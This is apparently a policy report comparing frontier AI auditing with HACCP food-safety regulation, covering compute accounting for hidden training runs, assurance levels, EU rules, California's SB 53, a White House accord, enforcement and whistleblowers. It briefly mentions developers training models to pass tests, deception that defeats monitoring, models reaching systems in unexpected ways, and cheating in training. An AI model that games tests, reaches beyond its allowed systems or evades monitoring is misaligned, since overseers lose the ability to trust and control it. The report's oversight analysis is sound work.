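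Accurate records of one training run don't rule out another, unrecorded one. An auditor can look for hidden runs through compute accounting, comparing the computing power a company has with the work it says it did. For example, 100,000 chips running for 30 days provide three million chip-days. If the company's records account for only 2.7 million, the missing 300,000 would be enough for a month-long run on 10,000 chips.

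### How much would an auditor see?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. At higher levels, the auditor needs more access and relies less on what the company tells it. The table gives the paper's assessment as of January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | What an auditor could find | What an auditor could miss | Readiness |
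|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Questions to several versions of the model, selected documents, key staff | Obvious dangerous capabilities and glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs and data, decision records, staff from several departments | Carelessness and selective reporting of test results | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
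| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and detailed logs, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and undisclosed major runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 |

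AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, and the dates given for them assumed significant investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. With great uncertainty, they estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

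AAL-2 is the lowest level at which someone could properly check Larch's plan. An AAL-1 auditor might read the worksheet and interview the person responsible for it, but would mostly have to trust the company's claim that staff had sampled every block of training. At AAL-2, the auditor could inspect a sample of the logs, repeat some of the tests and see how managers handled flagged episodes. Neither level is designed to catch a determined liar, so auditors at either level might have accepted a butcher's false records, as Welsh council inspectors did.

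Even auditors with deep access can reach conclusions that soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as company governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the running system continuously. Each certificate would name the model version and safeguards it covers, and would lapse or come under review after an important change. HACCP requires reassessment for the same reason, but frontier developers change their products much more often than canneries do.

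Confidentiality is an obstacle because auditors with full access could leak what they see. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as they do in company mergers. Brundage and colleagues also want secure test environments in which the developer can't watch or influence the tests, since it might otherwise train a model to pass them. They cite test facilities run by food safety regulators as a precedent. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have taken part in a trial of one system for mutually protected tests, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

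The favourable audit of Peanut Corporation's plant also shows why it matters who pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but recognise that an auditor may still soften its findings to win the next contract. They propose limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Independent experts will be hard to find at any level, because many specialists in frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it.

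### What do existing rules already require?

Three sets of rules cover parts of a HACCP plan. They differ in their legal force and in what they ask developers to do.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by the amount of computing used to train them. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements in August 2026.

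The chapter comes closest to HACCP. A developer that signs must identify and analyse serious risks, set measurable levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable. It may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also monitor the model after release, report serious incidents, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, with some exceptions, such as when the developer can't find qualified ones.

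California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. This is almost purely management-based regulation, because the company writes the plan and the state can penalise it for not following it. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must explain how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

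The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

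The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the White House announced deadlines agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

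The statement names at least one hazard, since the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The limit of zero outside connections, suggested earlier for cybersecurity tests, would suit this hazard, but each company sets its own minimum standards.

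The table compares the three with HACCP's principles. For the accord, it covers only the commitments in the December announcement.

| HACCP principle | EU safety chapter | SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Yes, for serious large-scale risks | Partly: the company describes how it assesses catastrophic risks | One hazard named, no analysis required |
| Critical control points | No: safeguards required, but not tied to particular training steps | No | No |
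| Critical limits | Partly: the company sets measurable levels of acceptable risk | Partly: the company sets and publishes its own thresholds | Possibly, in the companies' minimum standards |
| Monitoring | Yes, during development and after release | Partly: incidents and risks from internal use | Yes, by an internal team and an auditor |
| Corrective actions | Yes, including withholding or withdrawing a model | Partly: the company describes how it responds to incidents | None announced |
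| Validation and verification | Partly: outside evaluation, with exceptions | Weak: no compulsory audit | Partly: an auditor and a board review |
| Documentation | Yes, with long-term record keeping | Partly: published reports, but no full training record | None announced |

The second row shows the most important gap. All three approaches assess whether a company manages its risks, but none requires it to identify the training step where it controls each hazard. A developer could comply with the EU chapter mainly by testing the finished model and adding safeguards around it. All three also leave the company to set its own limits, so they don't establish how much cheating in training is safe, which is the question that stopped Larch's team.

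The accord's timetable leaves little time for a serious audit. The board committees are due to meet a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, but Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to take months. The first reviews may therefore rely mainly on the companies' own accounts. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Voluntary standards may still have some legal effect. Kierans and colleagues argue that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. A person harmed by a model might point to a standard that its developer promised to meet but didn't. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the victim would need records to prove their case.

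### Who could stop a release?

In practice, the company's own leaders usually make the decision, and they also bear the cost of a delay. The board could overrule them. Under the accord, a board committee will review compliance, but the published commitments include no power for the committee or the auditor to block a model.

The European Commission has the clearest power of any outside body. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, and withdraw or recall it. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so it would have to find a problem and act quickly. Its powers over the EU market also don't prevent a company from using the model internally in another country.

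California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most $100,000 per violation, which is tiny compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, so its expected fine at the same 10% chance is at most €60 million.

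The federal government can use export controls to restrict who receives a model. Those controls serve national security and foreign policy, so they don't depend on whether the developer followed its safety plan. Meat inspectors have more direct power because a plant can't sell uninspected meat, although the Supreme Beef case limited the grounds on which they can use that power.

Customers and insurers could also pressure developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that auditors assume the worst if a company withholds information without a good reason. A developer whose certificate lapsed could then lose sales. This pressure would work best for products sold to governments and large companies, but would do little about a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally.

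### What protects staff who report false records?

An employee may be the only person who can tell an outsider that a record is false. A critic quoted by Coglianese and Lazer warned in 1997 that HACCP gave companies little reason not to falsify records unless the law protected whistleblowers. The 2011 food safety law banned retaliation against employees of FDA-regulated food companies who report violations.

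SB 53 gives similar protection to AI employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to certain people in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made a report what the company is doing about it.

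The definition leaves gaps that matter for training records. Suppose an engineer who builds coding tasks sees a colleague backdate a task's safety certificate. The engineer may not count as someone who manages critical safety incidents. The false internal record also isn't necessarily a violation of SB 53, which bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the company's framework. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it also requires a reasonable belief that someone broke the law. A contractor who grades a model's answers may have even less protection.

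The EU's whistleblower rules cover a wider group, protecting contractors and former staff as well as employees. They have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Developers that sign the code of practice also commit not to retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities. It is unclear how far the EU rules would help someone working in California.

For the highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues propose also paying rewards to people who reveal stolen models or unexplained computing. A company could start more cheaply by letting its auditor interview staff without managers present. The interviews should include the people who write and grade training tasks, because they see the entries being made.
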